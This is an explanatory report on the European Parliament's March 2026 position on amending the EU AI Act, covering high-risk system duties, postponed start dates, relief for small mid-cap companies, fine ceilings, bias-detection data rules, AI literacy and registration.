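# Small mid-cap support, business flexibilities and product-law carve-outs in the European Parliament's 2026 position on the AI Act

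## The AI Act's high-risk duties and the 2026 proposal to amend them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few AI practices, sets transparency rules for some others, and regulates general-purpose models separately. Its strictest duties short of a ban are for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans. On 26 March 2026, before those duties had begun to apply, the European Parliament voted for amendments to the Act. It wanted lighter treatment for small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) without becoming large. It also wanted fewer obligations for business generally, and an end to the Act's direct high-risk duties for products such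 as toys, lifts and medical devices, which other EU laws already regulate.

Most of the duties fall on a system's provider. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act binds providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so relief for providers also helps American and Chinese companies unless lawmakers limit it by another criterion, such as company size.

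### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(2) of the Act, a system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, and Annex III lists these uses. *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament press release of March 2026, gives the areas they fall into as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management.

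Under Article 6(3), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system in these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt, and must document that judgement before selling the system.

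The other route to high-risk status is through products. Under Article 6(1), an AI system must meet two conditions. First, it must be a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, meaning roughly a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Second, the product must be of a type that an outside body has to check before sale. A chatbot in a toy is therefore not high-risk merely because a toy safety law exists.

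Annex I has two lists of product laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows the twelve that Section A originally held:

- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft and personal watercraft
- lifts
- equipment for explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableways
- personal protective equipment
- gas appliances
- medical devices
- in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests

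Section B is mostly about transport. It covers civil aviation, aviation security, cars and their trailers, motorcycles and other light vehicles, tractors and forestry vehicles, marine equipment and railways.

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, alongside those of the product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and their manufacturers must meet the high-risk requirements only once the EU has written them into the product law or the detailed rules under it.

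### What a provider must do

The first duty is risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* describes as a process that runs through the system's whole life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and inform the deployer about them. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

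Six further requirements follow in Articles 10 to 15:

- Data (Article 10): train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, and look for biases in them.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): write a file from which authorities and outside assessors can judge whether the system complies.
- Record-keeping (Article 12): build the system so that it logs events automatically.
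- Information for deployers (Article 13): supply instructions that let the deployer understand the output and use it properly.
- Human oversight (Article 14): design the system so that a person can supervise it and, where necessary, override or stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): reach an appropriate level of each and hold it.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, the written policies and procedures the company uses to do all this consistently. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the AI system meets the requirements.

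The Act already reduces some of the duplicate work that makers of regulated products often complain about. As the European Commission's *Article 8* explains, providers whose products fall under Section A may merge the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that the product law prescribes. Article 9 allows the same for risk management. Merging does not remove any requirement, so a manufacturer that keeps one file instead of two must still show that its training data are sound and that a person can oversee the system.

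### Who checks, and against what

Providers carry out some conformity assessments themselves, while others require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to test and certify. Providers generally assess systems for the uses in Annex III themselves, and only biometric systems may need a notified body. Products under Section A follow the procedure in their own product law, and the same assessment covers the AI requirements.

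Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The Act relies heavily on these standards because its wording is general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure it. A company may comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself what the law requires and persuade an authority that it was right.

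Several product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Article 43(3), in the version that the Official Journal of the European Union published in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a company that has always certified its own products must pay for an outside assessment once it builds in high-risk AI, and it must find a notified body competent to do it.

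Notified bodies for high-risk AI were also scarce, because member states were late in designating them. The final law therefore lets notified bodies already authorised under a Section A product law assess high-risk AI, if that authorisation shows they meet certain criteria in the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

### How the amendment began

Political calls for simplification predate the problems with standards. In April 2024, Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, reported to EU leaders on the single market and the national barriers that keep European companies from growing. Mario Draghi, who had led both the European Central Bank and an Italian government, followed in September with a report on competitiveness. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Maria Niestadt (2026) of the Parliament's research service writes that Draghi's report argued that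 accumulating rules raise compliance costs and keep new companies out of the market, and that he asked the EU to give special consideration to both SMEs and mid-caps. In February 2025 the Commission adopted a programme to reduce regulatory burdens.

The European Commission then asked companies and others about digital rules. Three consultations in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew 513, and a panel of SMEs added 106. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission reported learning that member states were late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies that the AI Act depends on, and that companies still lacked harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. Niestadt records that several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for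 one. SMEs mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes in the law.

The complaint about missing support was fair, and the Commission was partly to blame. Article 6 required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. Months after that deadline, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for public comment until 23 July 2026. A provider planning for the original start date of 2 August would have had ten days between the end of the consultation and the start of its duties.

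The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a law that amends existing legislation in many places at once. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, extending some SME privileges to small mid-caps and easing several other obligations. It left the twelve laws in Section A where they were. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were "technical in nature" and left no real policy options to compare. Niestadt notes that some stakeholders disagreed, and that the Commission's guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternatives. Parliament had urged the Commission in September 2025 to prepare one for every legislative proposal.

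### The votes of March 2026

Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for the proposal, and each appointed a rapporteur, the member who leads the drafting and negotiates on the committee's behalf. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, was rapporteur for the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, was rapporteur for the committee on civil liberties.

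Kokalari and McNamara expressed different priorities in their statements after the committee vote, which the European Parliament published together. Kokalari wanted predictable rules without overlaps between the AI Act and product laws, and said that Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products." McNamara spoke of a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept, and singled out the added ban on "nudifier" apps, AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the final law, the ban starts on 2 December 2026.

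The committees adopted the joint text on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. This gave Parliament its mandate for talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The committees had restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. They had also gone well beyond its proposal by deleting Section A and moving its laws to Section B, which Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, called one of the most structurally significant changes in the Omnibus. The Council took a less far-reaching position on 13 March, asking the Commission for guidance to help makers of regulated products comply with the Act as it stood.

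### More time for companies of every size

Parliament and the Council largely agreed on delaying the high-risk duties. The original Act would have applied them from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products. The Commission proposed tying the dates to its confirmation that standards or other support tools were available. The duties would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

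Parliament and Council turned those outer limits into fixed dates, and the final law keeps them:

| High-risk AI systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Inside Privacy attributes the choice of fixed dates to a shared worry that a moving date would leave companies guessing. Business lobbies had disagreed on this point. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small businesses, considered it necessary to link the dates to the availability of standards and official guidance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines and named the same two dates that the lawmakers chose. This does not prove that the association influenced the lawmakers,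 since the dates were already in the Commission's text. Fixed dates give all companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, but if the standards are delayed again, the duties will apply before the standards are ready. A company with a large legal department can cope with that more easily than a firm of thirty people.

The grace period in Article 111(2) of the Act exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it was on the market before they began to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For most systems, this exemption has no end date. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The final law ties it to the new start dates, so the postponement also increases the number of exempt systems.

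A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, adds that the test concerns the type and model, so the date that counts is when the first unit reached the EU market. If a lift manufacturer lawfully sells a single lift with a new AI safety system in July 2028, it can keep selling the identical system for years without obtaining a new certificate or meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties. A rival that launches a similar system that September must meet all of those duties. The exemption most benefits makers of durable goods whose designs stay the same, and is less useful to software companies that rework their products every few months. People affected by an exempt system, such as lift passengers or job applicants, lack the Act's high-risk safeguards for as long as its design remains unchanged.

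Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. The Act's bans also apply to systems of any age.

None of this depends on a company's size or sector, but the rest of Parliament's position was more selective. Its measures for business fall into three groups: support for small mid-caps, flexibility in obligations that many companies share, and carve-outs for products that already have their own safety laws. Parliament and Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the result on 16 June, according to Niestadt's online summary of *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

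## Support for small mid-cap companies

The Commission proposed extending SME privileges to small mid-caps (SMCs), and Parliament accepted most of the proposal. Parliament was stricter than the Commission on fines, refusing to lower the ceiling for SMCs that engage in banned AI practices, and the final law follows Parliament on this point. The support is modest. An SMC may document its high-risk AI on a simplified form and faces lower maximum fines for most breaches, but its AI systems must meet the same requirements as anyone else's.

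### Which companies qualify

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes its definition of an SMC from a Commission recommendation of May 2025. According to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025), an SMC is a company that is not an SME and has fewer than 750 employees. It must also have either an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total, meaning the value of its assets, of at most €129 million. Each limit is three times the corresponding limit for SMEs:

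| | Employees | Annual turnover | or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| SMC | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A company must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits, turnover or assets. According to the recommendation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), trading companies have high turnover by nature, so turnover alone would be a poor measure of size. The rule includes some companies that few people would call mid-sized. An independent bank with 500 employees, €4 billion in assets and €120 million in turnover is an SMC. So is a software company with 300 employees, €400 million in turnover and €100 million in assets. The definition has no nationality test, so companies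 from outside the EU can also qualify.

The size test takes ownership into account, because otherwise a corporation could obtain relief by putting its AI business into a small subsidiary. If one company controls another, usually through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint most of the board, the two are "linked enterprises", and each must add all of the other's staff, turnover and assets to its own. If one holds 25% or more of the other without controlling it, they are "partner enterprises", and each adds the other's figures in proportion to the holding.

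If an industrial group with 1,000 employees holds 10% of a company with 600, the company counts only its own employees and is an SMC. If the group holds 30%, the company must add 300 of the group's employees, which brings the total to 900 and makes it too large to be an SMC. If the group holds 60%, the company must add all 1,000.

A company is normally disqualified, whatever its size, if public bodies control 25% or more of it. Venture capital funds, universities and institutional investors, however, may hold 25% or more without becoming partners, provided they are not linked to the company. Even an investment fund with a majority stake is not linked to the companies it owns, and those companies are not linked to each other, if all of them keep separate accounts and the fund has a predefined plan to sell. A company owned by a large private equity fund can therefore qualify on its own figures.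 The SME definition, which dates from 2003, has no such rule for funds, so a fund-owned firm with 200 employees may fail the SME test because of its owner's other companies and still be an SMC.

Headcount is the number of people who worked full-time for the whole year. Part-time and seasonal staff count as fractions, and apprentices are not counted. A company keeps its old status until it has exceeded a limit for two consecutive accounting periods, so it does not lose the relief after one exceptional year. Companies may declare their own status, subject to checks by the authorities.

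### The €200 million limit in other laws

Some reports give higher limits. The trade association European Family Businesses' page *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* describes SMCs as companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover below €200 million or a balance sheet total below €172 million. Those figures come from a provisional agreement that Parliament and the Council reached on 9 June 2026 on Omnibus IV, a separate package that extends SME privileges to SMCs in several other laws. The Commission had proposed 750 employees and €150 million for that package too. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of 'small mid-caps'*, a few governments wanted wider limits and persuaded the Council in September 2025.

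Omnibus IV would not amend the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) lists the laws it would amend, among them the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's rules on batteries. The AI Act's definition refers to the recommendation, so the June agreement does not raise the Act's limits, which would change only if the Commission revised the recommendation or lawmakers amended the Act again. Once Omnibus IV is law, a company with 900 employees could be a small mid-cap under data protection rules and a large company under the AI Act, although both laws may apply to the same recruitment software.

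### The case for a separate category

The Commission's main argument is that the old rules could discourage companies from growing. An SME that grew past 250 employees became a large enterprise under EU law and faced a sharp rise in obligations, which Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies* describes as a "cliff-edge". The final law's recitals give the same reason and add that SMCs face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs. The category is broad, with EUbusiness counting about 38,000 SMCs among the 43,420 companies that previously ranked as large.

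The argument is stronger for some laws than for the AI Act. The GDPR, for example, exempts many organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, so a company can acquire a new duty as it grows. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply even to a company with five employees. A provider that outgrew SME status lost only a few privileges, chiefly simplified paperwork, lower maximum fines and cheaper access to assessments and test programmes. The new category reduces that loss for some of them, but it also creates a second threshold at 750 employees, where a company loses the SMC benefits.

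The evidence for treating SMCs like SMEs is also mixed. A study cited in the recitals of the Commission's recommendation found that mid-caps are stronger and more innovative than SMEs, usually grow faster and cope better with digitalisation. But they share some of the SMEs' problems, such as paperwork and a shortage of skilled staff, and they lag behind large companies in important respects. A software company with 600 employees probably finds technical documentation a burden, but it is more likely than a company with 20 employees to have someone who can write it.

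The Commission wanted the Act's measures for small providers to be "extended to SMCs". Parliament's version of the recital limits the extension to cases where it is appropriate and safeguards the Act's objectives and level of protection. The final law keeps that wording.

The table compares the main measures. Its middle columns follow the negotiators' four-column table of 8 May 2026, which lists the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement.

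| Measure | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation (Article 11) | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs |
| Quality management in proportion to size (Article 17) | Names SMEs and SMCs | Names SMEs and SMCs | Names SMEs and SMCs |
| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | SMEs | SMEs | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises |
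| Attention in guidance and codes of conduct (Articles 70, 95 and 96) | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs |
| Lower fine ceilings for SMCs (Article 99) | All breaches | All except banned practices, and not for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models | All except banned practices |

### The simplified documentation form

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain, including details of the system's design, development, data, testing, risk management and human oversight. Article 11 already let SMEs supply this information "in a simplified manner", on a form that the Commission has to design. Parliament agreed with the Commission and the Council that SMCs should be able to use the form too.

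The relief changes how an SMC presents its technical documentation. The SMC must still cover every element of Annex IV and show that its system complies. If it chooses the simplified route, it must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept that form when they assess the system, so they cannot routinely demand the long version. This rule is less useful to most providers of systems for Annex III uses, such as recruitment or exam grading, because they assess their own systems and seldom deal with a notified body. They benefit mainly from having a clear template.

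The final law leaves the form's design almost entirely to the Commission, and that design will determine how much work the form saves. The original Act required the Commission to write it for the needs of small and micro enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees. The amended article adds medium-sized companies and SMCs, so one form now has to suit both a start-up with a single product and a manufacturer with 700 employees and dozens of products. A form short enough to help the start-up might leave out details that an assessor needs about the manufacturer's systems.

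The final law also sets no deadline for the form, although it requires the Commission to issue guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws by 1 August 2027 and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Until the Commission issues the form, an SMC cannot use the simplified route and must plan for the full file. The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, and companies need to start their documentation well before then, while they are still designing and testing. A form issued in late 2027 would therefore save little work on the first systems covered by the rules.

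### Two rules on quality management

A provider's quality management system must cover the thirteen subjects listed in Article 17, including design control, testing, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. Two provisions take the provider's size into account, but only one helps SMCs.

Under Article 17(2), a provider implements the required elements of its quality management system in proportion to the size of its organisation. The amendment names SMCs alongside SMEs as companies for which this matters most. This changes very little, because the original paragraph applied to providers of every size and SMCs could already rely on it. At most, the mention gives an SMC a stronger argument if an authority expects it to have the procedures of a multinational. Every provider must still apply the rigour needed to make its systems comply.

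Article 63 lets some companies fulfil certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way, which the Commission is to describe in guidelines. The original Act offered this only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, and only if they had no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission proposed opening it to all SMEs and dropping the condition on partner and linked enterprises. Parliament agreed, though its text names "SMEs, including start-ups, and micro enterprises", and microenterprises are already SMEs by definition. The Council restored the condition, and the final law keeps it.

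Parliament therefore never asked for SMCs to benefit from Article 63, and neither did the Commission or the Council. Some accounts get this wrong, including *Digital Omnibus on AI: The Trilogue Deal Is Done*, a June 2026 alert that lists the simplified option in Article 63 among the benefits that the final text extends to SMCs. The mistake is understandable because the Commission had planned guidelines on simplified quality management for both SMEs and SMCs, although its amendment mentioned only SMEs.

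The Council's condition affects many young companies. A start-up with 40 employees that owns a sales subsidiary in another country loses the simplified option because it has a linked enterprise, even if the two companies together have only 45 employees. A start-up also loses the option if a manufacturer buys 25% of it as a strategic investment. Both start-ups remain SMEs and keep their other privileges, but for quality management they can rely only on the general rule of proportionality, like an SMC.

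The law sets no date for the guidelines on Article 63 or for the documentation form. The guidelines may not lower the level of protection or remove the need to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 63(2), which the amendment does not change, companies using the simplified option must still meet the Act's other duties, including risk management and the reporting of serious incidents.

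### Guidance, codes and test programmes

The amendments also add SMCs to several provisions on official help. National authorities may give guidance on the Act, in particular to SMEs and SMCs. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of both when it writes guidelines. The AI Office (the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act) and the member states must take the interests of both into account when they encourage codes of conduct. Parliament, the Council and the Commission all supported these additions.

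None of these provisions gives an SMC a right to anything specific. A national authority can decline to offer advice, and a company would find it hard to prove in court that the Commission had given it too little attention. The codes of conduct are voluntary and mainly concern AI systems that are not high-risk. Good guidance could still help a company more than the simplified form, since uncertainty about what the law requires was among the complaints that led to the Omnibus. But companies of every size will be able to use the same guidelines.

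The final law is more specific about regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox, and if it does, SMEs and SMCs get priority access. Few SMCs are likely to qualify, because the EU sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. An SMC that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model has to apply to a national sandbox instead.

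Small mid-caps (SMCs) get less support than SMEs on sandbox access and assessment fees. Under Article 62, member states must give SMEs based in the EU priority access to national sandboxes, and Article 58 makes access free for them apart from exceptional costs. The final law extends neither rule to SMCs. Article 62 also requires notified bodies' fees for assessing AI systems to reflect the needs of SME providers and to fall in proportion to their size. This may be the most valuable SME privilege for makers of regulated products, and the final law doesn't extend it to SMCs either. A medical device company that grows from 240 to 260 employees can keep using the simplified form, but it can no longer claim the reduced fees once it has lost SME status.

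### Duties that SMCs must meet in full

A small mid-cap company that provides a high-risk system must meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15 and complete the same conformity assessment as a large company. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The transparency rules and the bans on certain practices also apply.

The paperwork concessions apply only to providers. An SMC that only deploys high-risk AI, such as a retailer with 500 employees that buys software to screen job applicants, gets no reduction in its duties. It must still follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Such a company benefits only from official guidance and the lower fine ceilings.

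Parliament's plan to move product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B could also have limited its support for SMCs that make regulated products. Articles 11 and 17 do not apply directly to products under Section B. If the whole plan had become law, an SMC that makes lifts or medical devices would not have been subject to the AI Act's direct duties, but it would also have lost access to the simplified form unless the EU had written an equivalent into the product laws. The final law moved only the machinery law, so the problem is limited to machinery. The Commission must write AI requirements for machinery by 2 August 2028 and will have to decide whether to include a simplified form for smaller manufacturers.

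### Lower ceilings for fines

The change with the clearest financial value is in Article 99, which sets maximum fines. Each maximum is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and, under Article 99(6), whichever is lower for SMEs. The Commission and the Council wanted to add SMCs to Article 99(6). Parliament instead wrote a separate rule for them, now Article 99(6a), which applies the lower figure only to the fines in paragraphs 4 and 5.

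Paragraph 4 covers breaches of the duties for high-risk systems by providers, importers, distributors and deployers, and breaches of the transparency rules. Its ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover. Paragraph 5 covers false or misleading information to authorities and notified bodies, with a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%. Banned practices fall under paragraph 3, where the ceiling is €35 million or 7%. For an SMC with a turnover of €120 million, the three versions work out as follows:

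| Breach | Original Act | Commission and Council | Parliament and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | €8.4 million | €35 million |
| High-risk duties and transparency rules | €15 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| False or misleading information | €7.5 million | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

The original ceilings were out of proportion for companies of this size. A fine of €15 million would take 12.5% of this company's turnover, whereas a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most 3%, or €300 million. Under the new rule, the ceiling is 3% for both. The benefit shrinks as turnover rises. The ceiling for the software company with €400 million in turnover and few assets would fall only from €15 million to €12 million, and at €500 million in turnover there is no reduction, because 3% equals the fixed €15 million.

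These figures are ceilings, and an authority may impose much less. Article 99(7) of the original Act already required authorities to consider a company's size and turnover when setting a fine, so they did not have to fine an SMC €15 million. Under the amended Article 99(1), member states must also take the interests and economic viability of SMCs into account. The lower ceiling still gives a company certainty about the largest fine it could face, which matters to its lenders and insurers. It also weakens the deterrent for an SMC that might save more than €3.6 million by neglecting its duties.

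Where the AI Office is the supervisor, it applies the same ceilings. To force a company to comply, it can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €16,400 a day for the company in the example. The final law has no special rate for SMCs for these payments.

Parliament's refusal to lower the maximum fine for banned practices is easy to defend. The case for helping SMCs rests on the cost of compliance, and a company does not need a large legal department to avoid selling an app that undresses people in photographs. Other bans are less clear. For instance, the Act forbids AI that infers emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, so a company whose product monitors drivers for fatigue and stress could misjudge whether the ban applies.

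The refusal also leaves a sharp rise in maximum fines, of the kind the new category was supposed to remove. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it hires a few more employees and becomes an SMC, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover stays the same. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the jump comes when a company outgrows the SMC category. For an SMC with 740 employees and a turnover of €150 million, the maximum would then rise from €4.5 million to €15 million.

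Parliament's position also denied the lower ceilings on fines to SMCs that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Such a developer can have few employees and modest revenue while millions of people use its technology. The final law drops this exception. The Commission can still fine the developer under Article 101 for breaching the rules on the model itself, and that article has no reduction for SMCs. But if the developer also sells a high-risk system built on its model, its ceiling for breaches of the high-risk duties is the same as for any other SMC with equal turnover.

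## Other obligations eased for companies

Parliament's position also covered reliefs for companies of any size, concerning sensitive data, staff training, registration, testing and monitoring. Parliament kept two duties that the Commission wanted to abolish, tightened the rules on sensitive data, and asked for more help from suppliers whose technology is used in high-risk systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had noted concerns about whether the omnibus could simplify the rules and still protect fundamental rights. On testing, however, the Council asked for stronger safeguards than Parliament did.

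### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check whether its recruitment software ranks applicants from an ethnic minority too low, a company usually has to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. The original AI Act created one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, and only where the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

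The Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would extend the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. The processing would only have to be "necessary", which would give companies more room to argue that they need the data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. Parliament and the Council both tightened the article afterwards. The final law records only the opinion's date, and the timing does not show how far the opinion influenced either institution.

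The four-column table that the European Commission and the lawmakers used in their talks shows that Parliament put "strictly" back for providers of high-risk systems. For everyone else, Parliament required that the suspected bias be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Council added the same requirement.

After the committee vote, the European Parliament announced that its safeguards would allow such processing "only when strictly necessary". But for deployers, and for all systems outside the high-risk category, Parliament's amendments kept the word "necessary" in the article and used the stricter wording only in a recital. The Council had written "strictly necessary" into the article for everyone, and the final law follows the Council.

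A company that relies on the exception must meet six conditions, on top of the ordinary rules of data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality.
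- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

The fourth condition may cause the most trouble for small companies. A bank can have its own statisticians test a credit model, but a firm of 30 people would normally hire an outside specialist. Article 4a does not specify whether a contractor working on the firm's instructions counts as another party.

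Companies can use Article 4a earlier than they could have used Article 10(5), the rule it replaced. Article 10(5) was one of the high-risk requirements, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies, so the exception has been available since 27 July 2026. Providers can therefore look for bias and correct it before their high-risk duties begin, which is one of the reasons the European Parliament and Council give for the change.

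For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits checks for bias but does not require them. For example, an authority that uses AI to score applications for permits or licences may check whether the scores disadvantage a minority, but Article 4a does not oblige it to. The Council's draft predicted that companies would seldom need the exception for systems that are not high-risk, because these pose lower risks, but the final law omits that prediction. If the prediction proves wrong, many more organisations will hold data on people's ethnicity or health, and those people will depend on the six conditions for protection.

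### Staff AI literacy

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers nearly every business that uses AI, including an accountant's office with a chatbot. Its original version required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

The Commission wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty and instead require itself and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. The Council agreed, but added a reminder that providers and deployers of high-risk systems have separate duties on training and competence. Parliament restored a milder general duty, under which companies would have to take measures to support the improvement of their employees' AI literacy but would not have to guarantee that any individual reached a specific level. The final law adopts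 Parliament's approach and changes "improvement" to "development".

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council argue that a strict duty does not suit every provider and deployer and adds to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. They refer to data on that burden but do not say which data.

The old duty already required only best efforts, so the change is smaller than it looks. A company no longer has to work out what level of knowledge is sufficient and whether its staff have reached it. It still has to act by law, but offering a course that suits their work and the people affected by the AI is probably enough, even if some employees learn little.

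To help companies, the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations. Parliament had wanted formal guidance from the Commission and a duty to promote AI literacy among the general public, but the final article includes neither.

The final law also strengthens enforcement against some of the largest companies. Article 99 sets no specific ceiling for breaches of Article 4, so member states mostly decide the penalties. But the new Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, up to the same ceiling as for the high-risk duties. The office could therefore fine a very large online platform that fails to train the staff who run its AI.

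### Registering systems that escape high-risk status

A provider that judges its Annex III system exempt under Article 6(3) must document its reasons. The original Act also required the provider to register the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement and keep only the documentation requirement. Authorities could ask to see the documentation.

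Parliament rejected the proposal to remove the duty to register, and the final law keeps that duty. Providers have an interest in judging their own systems exempt, and without registration an authority would have had to learn of a system some other way before it could ask for the assessment.

The final law shortens the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 from the nine items of information listed in Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk, and point 9 was the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still enter its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and market status, and the condition in Article 6(3) on which it relies.

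The shorter entry saves the provider little work, since it must write the full assessment anyway, but it makes the database less useful. If a company registers its software for sorting job applications as performing a "narrow procedural task", a trade union can find that claim but not the reasoning behind it. A national authority can demand the assessment, but the entry no longer shows whether the software is on sale in its country. The recital calls registering these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and describes the shorter entry as more proportionate.

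### Sandboxes and real-world tests

A company in a regulatory sandbox remains liable for any damage it causes, but the authorities cannot fine it under the AI Act if it follows their guidance and the agreed sandbox plan in good faith. A company unsure how the Act applies to a new product can therefore find out at less risk.

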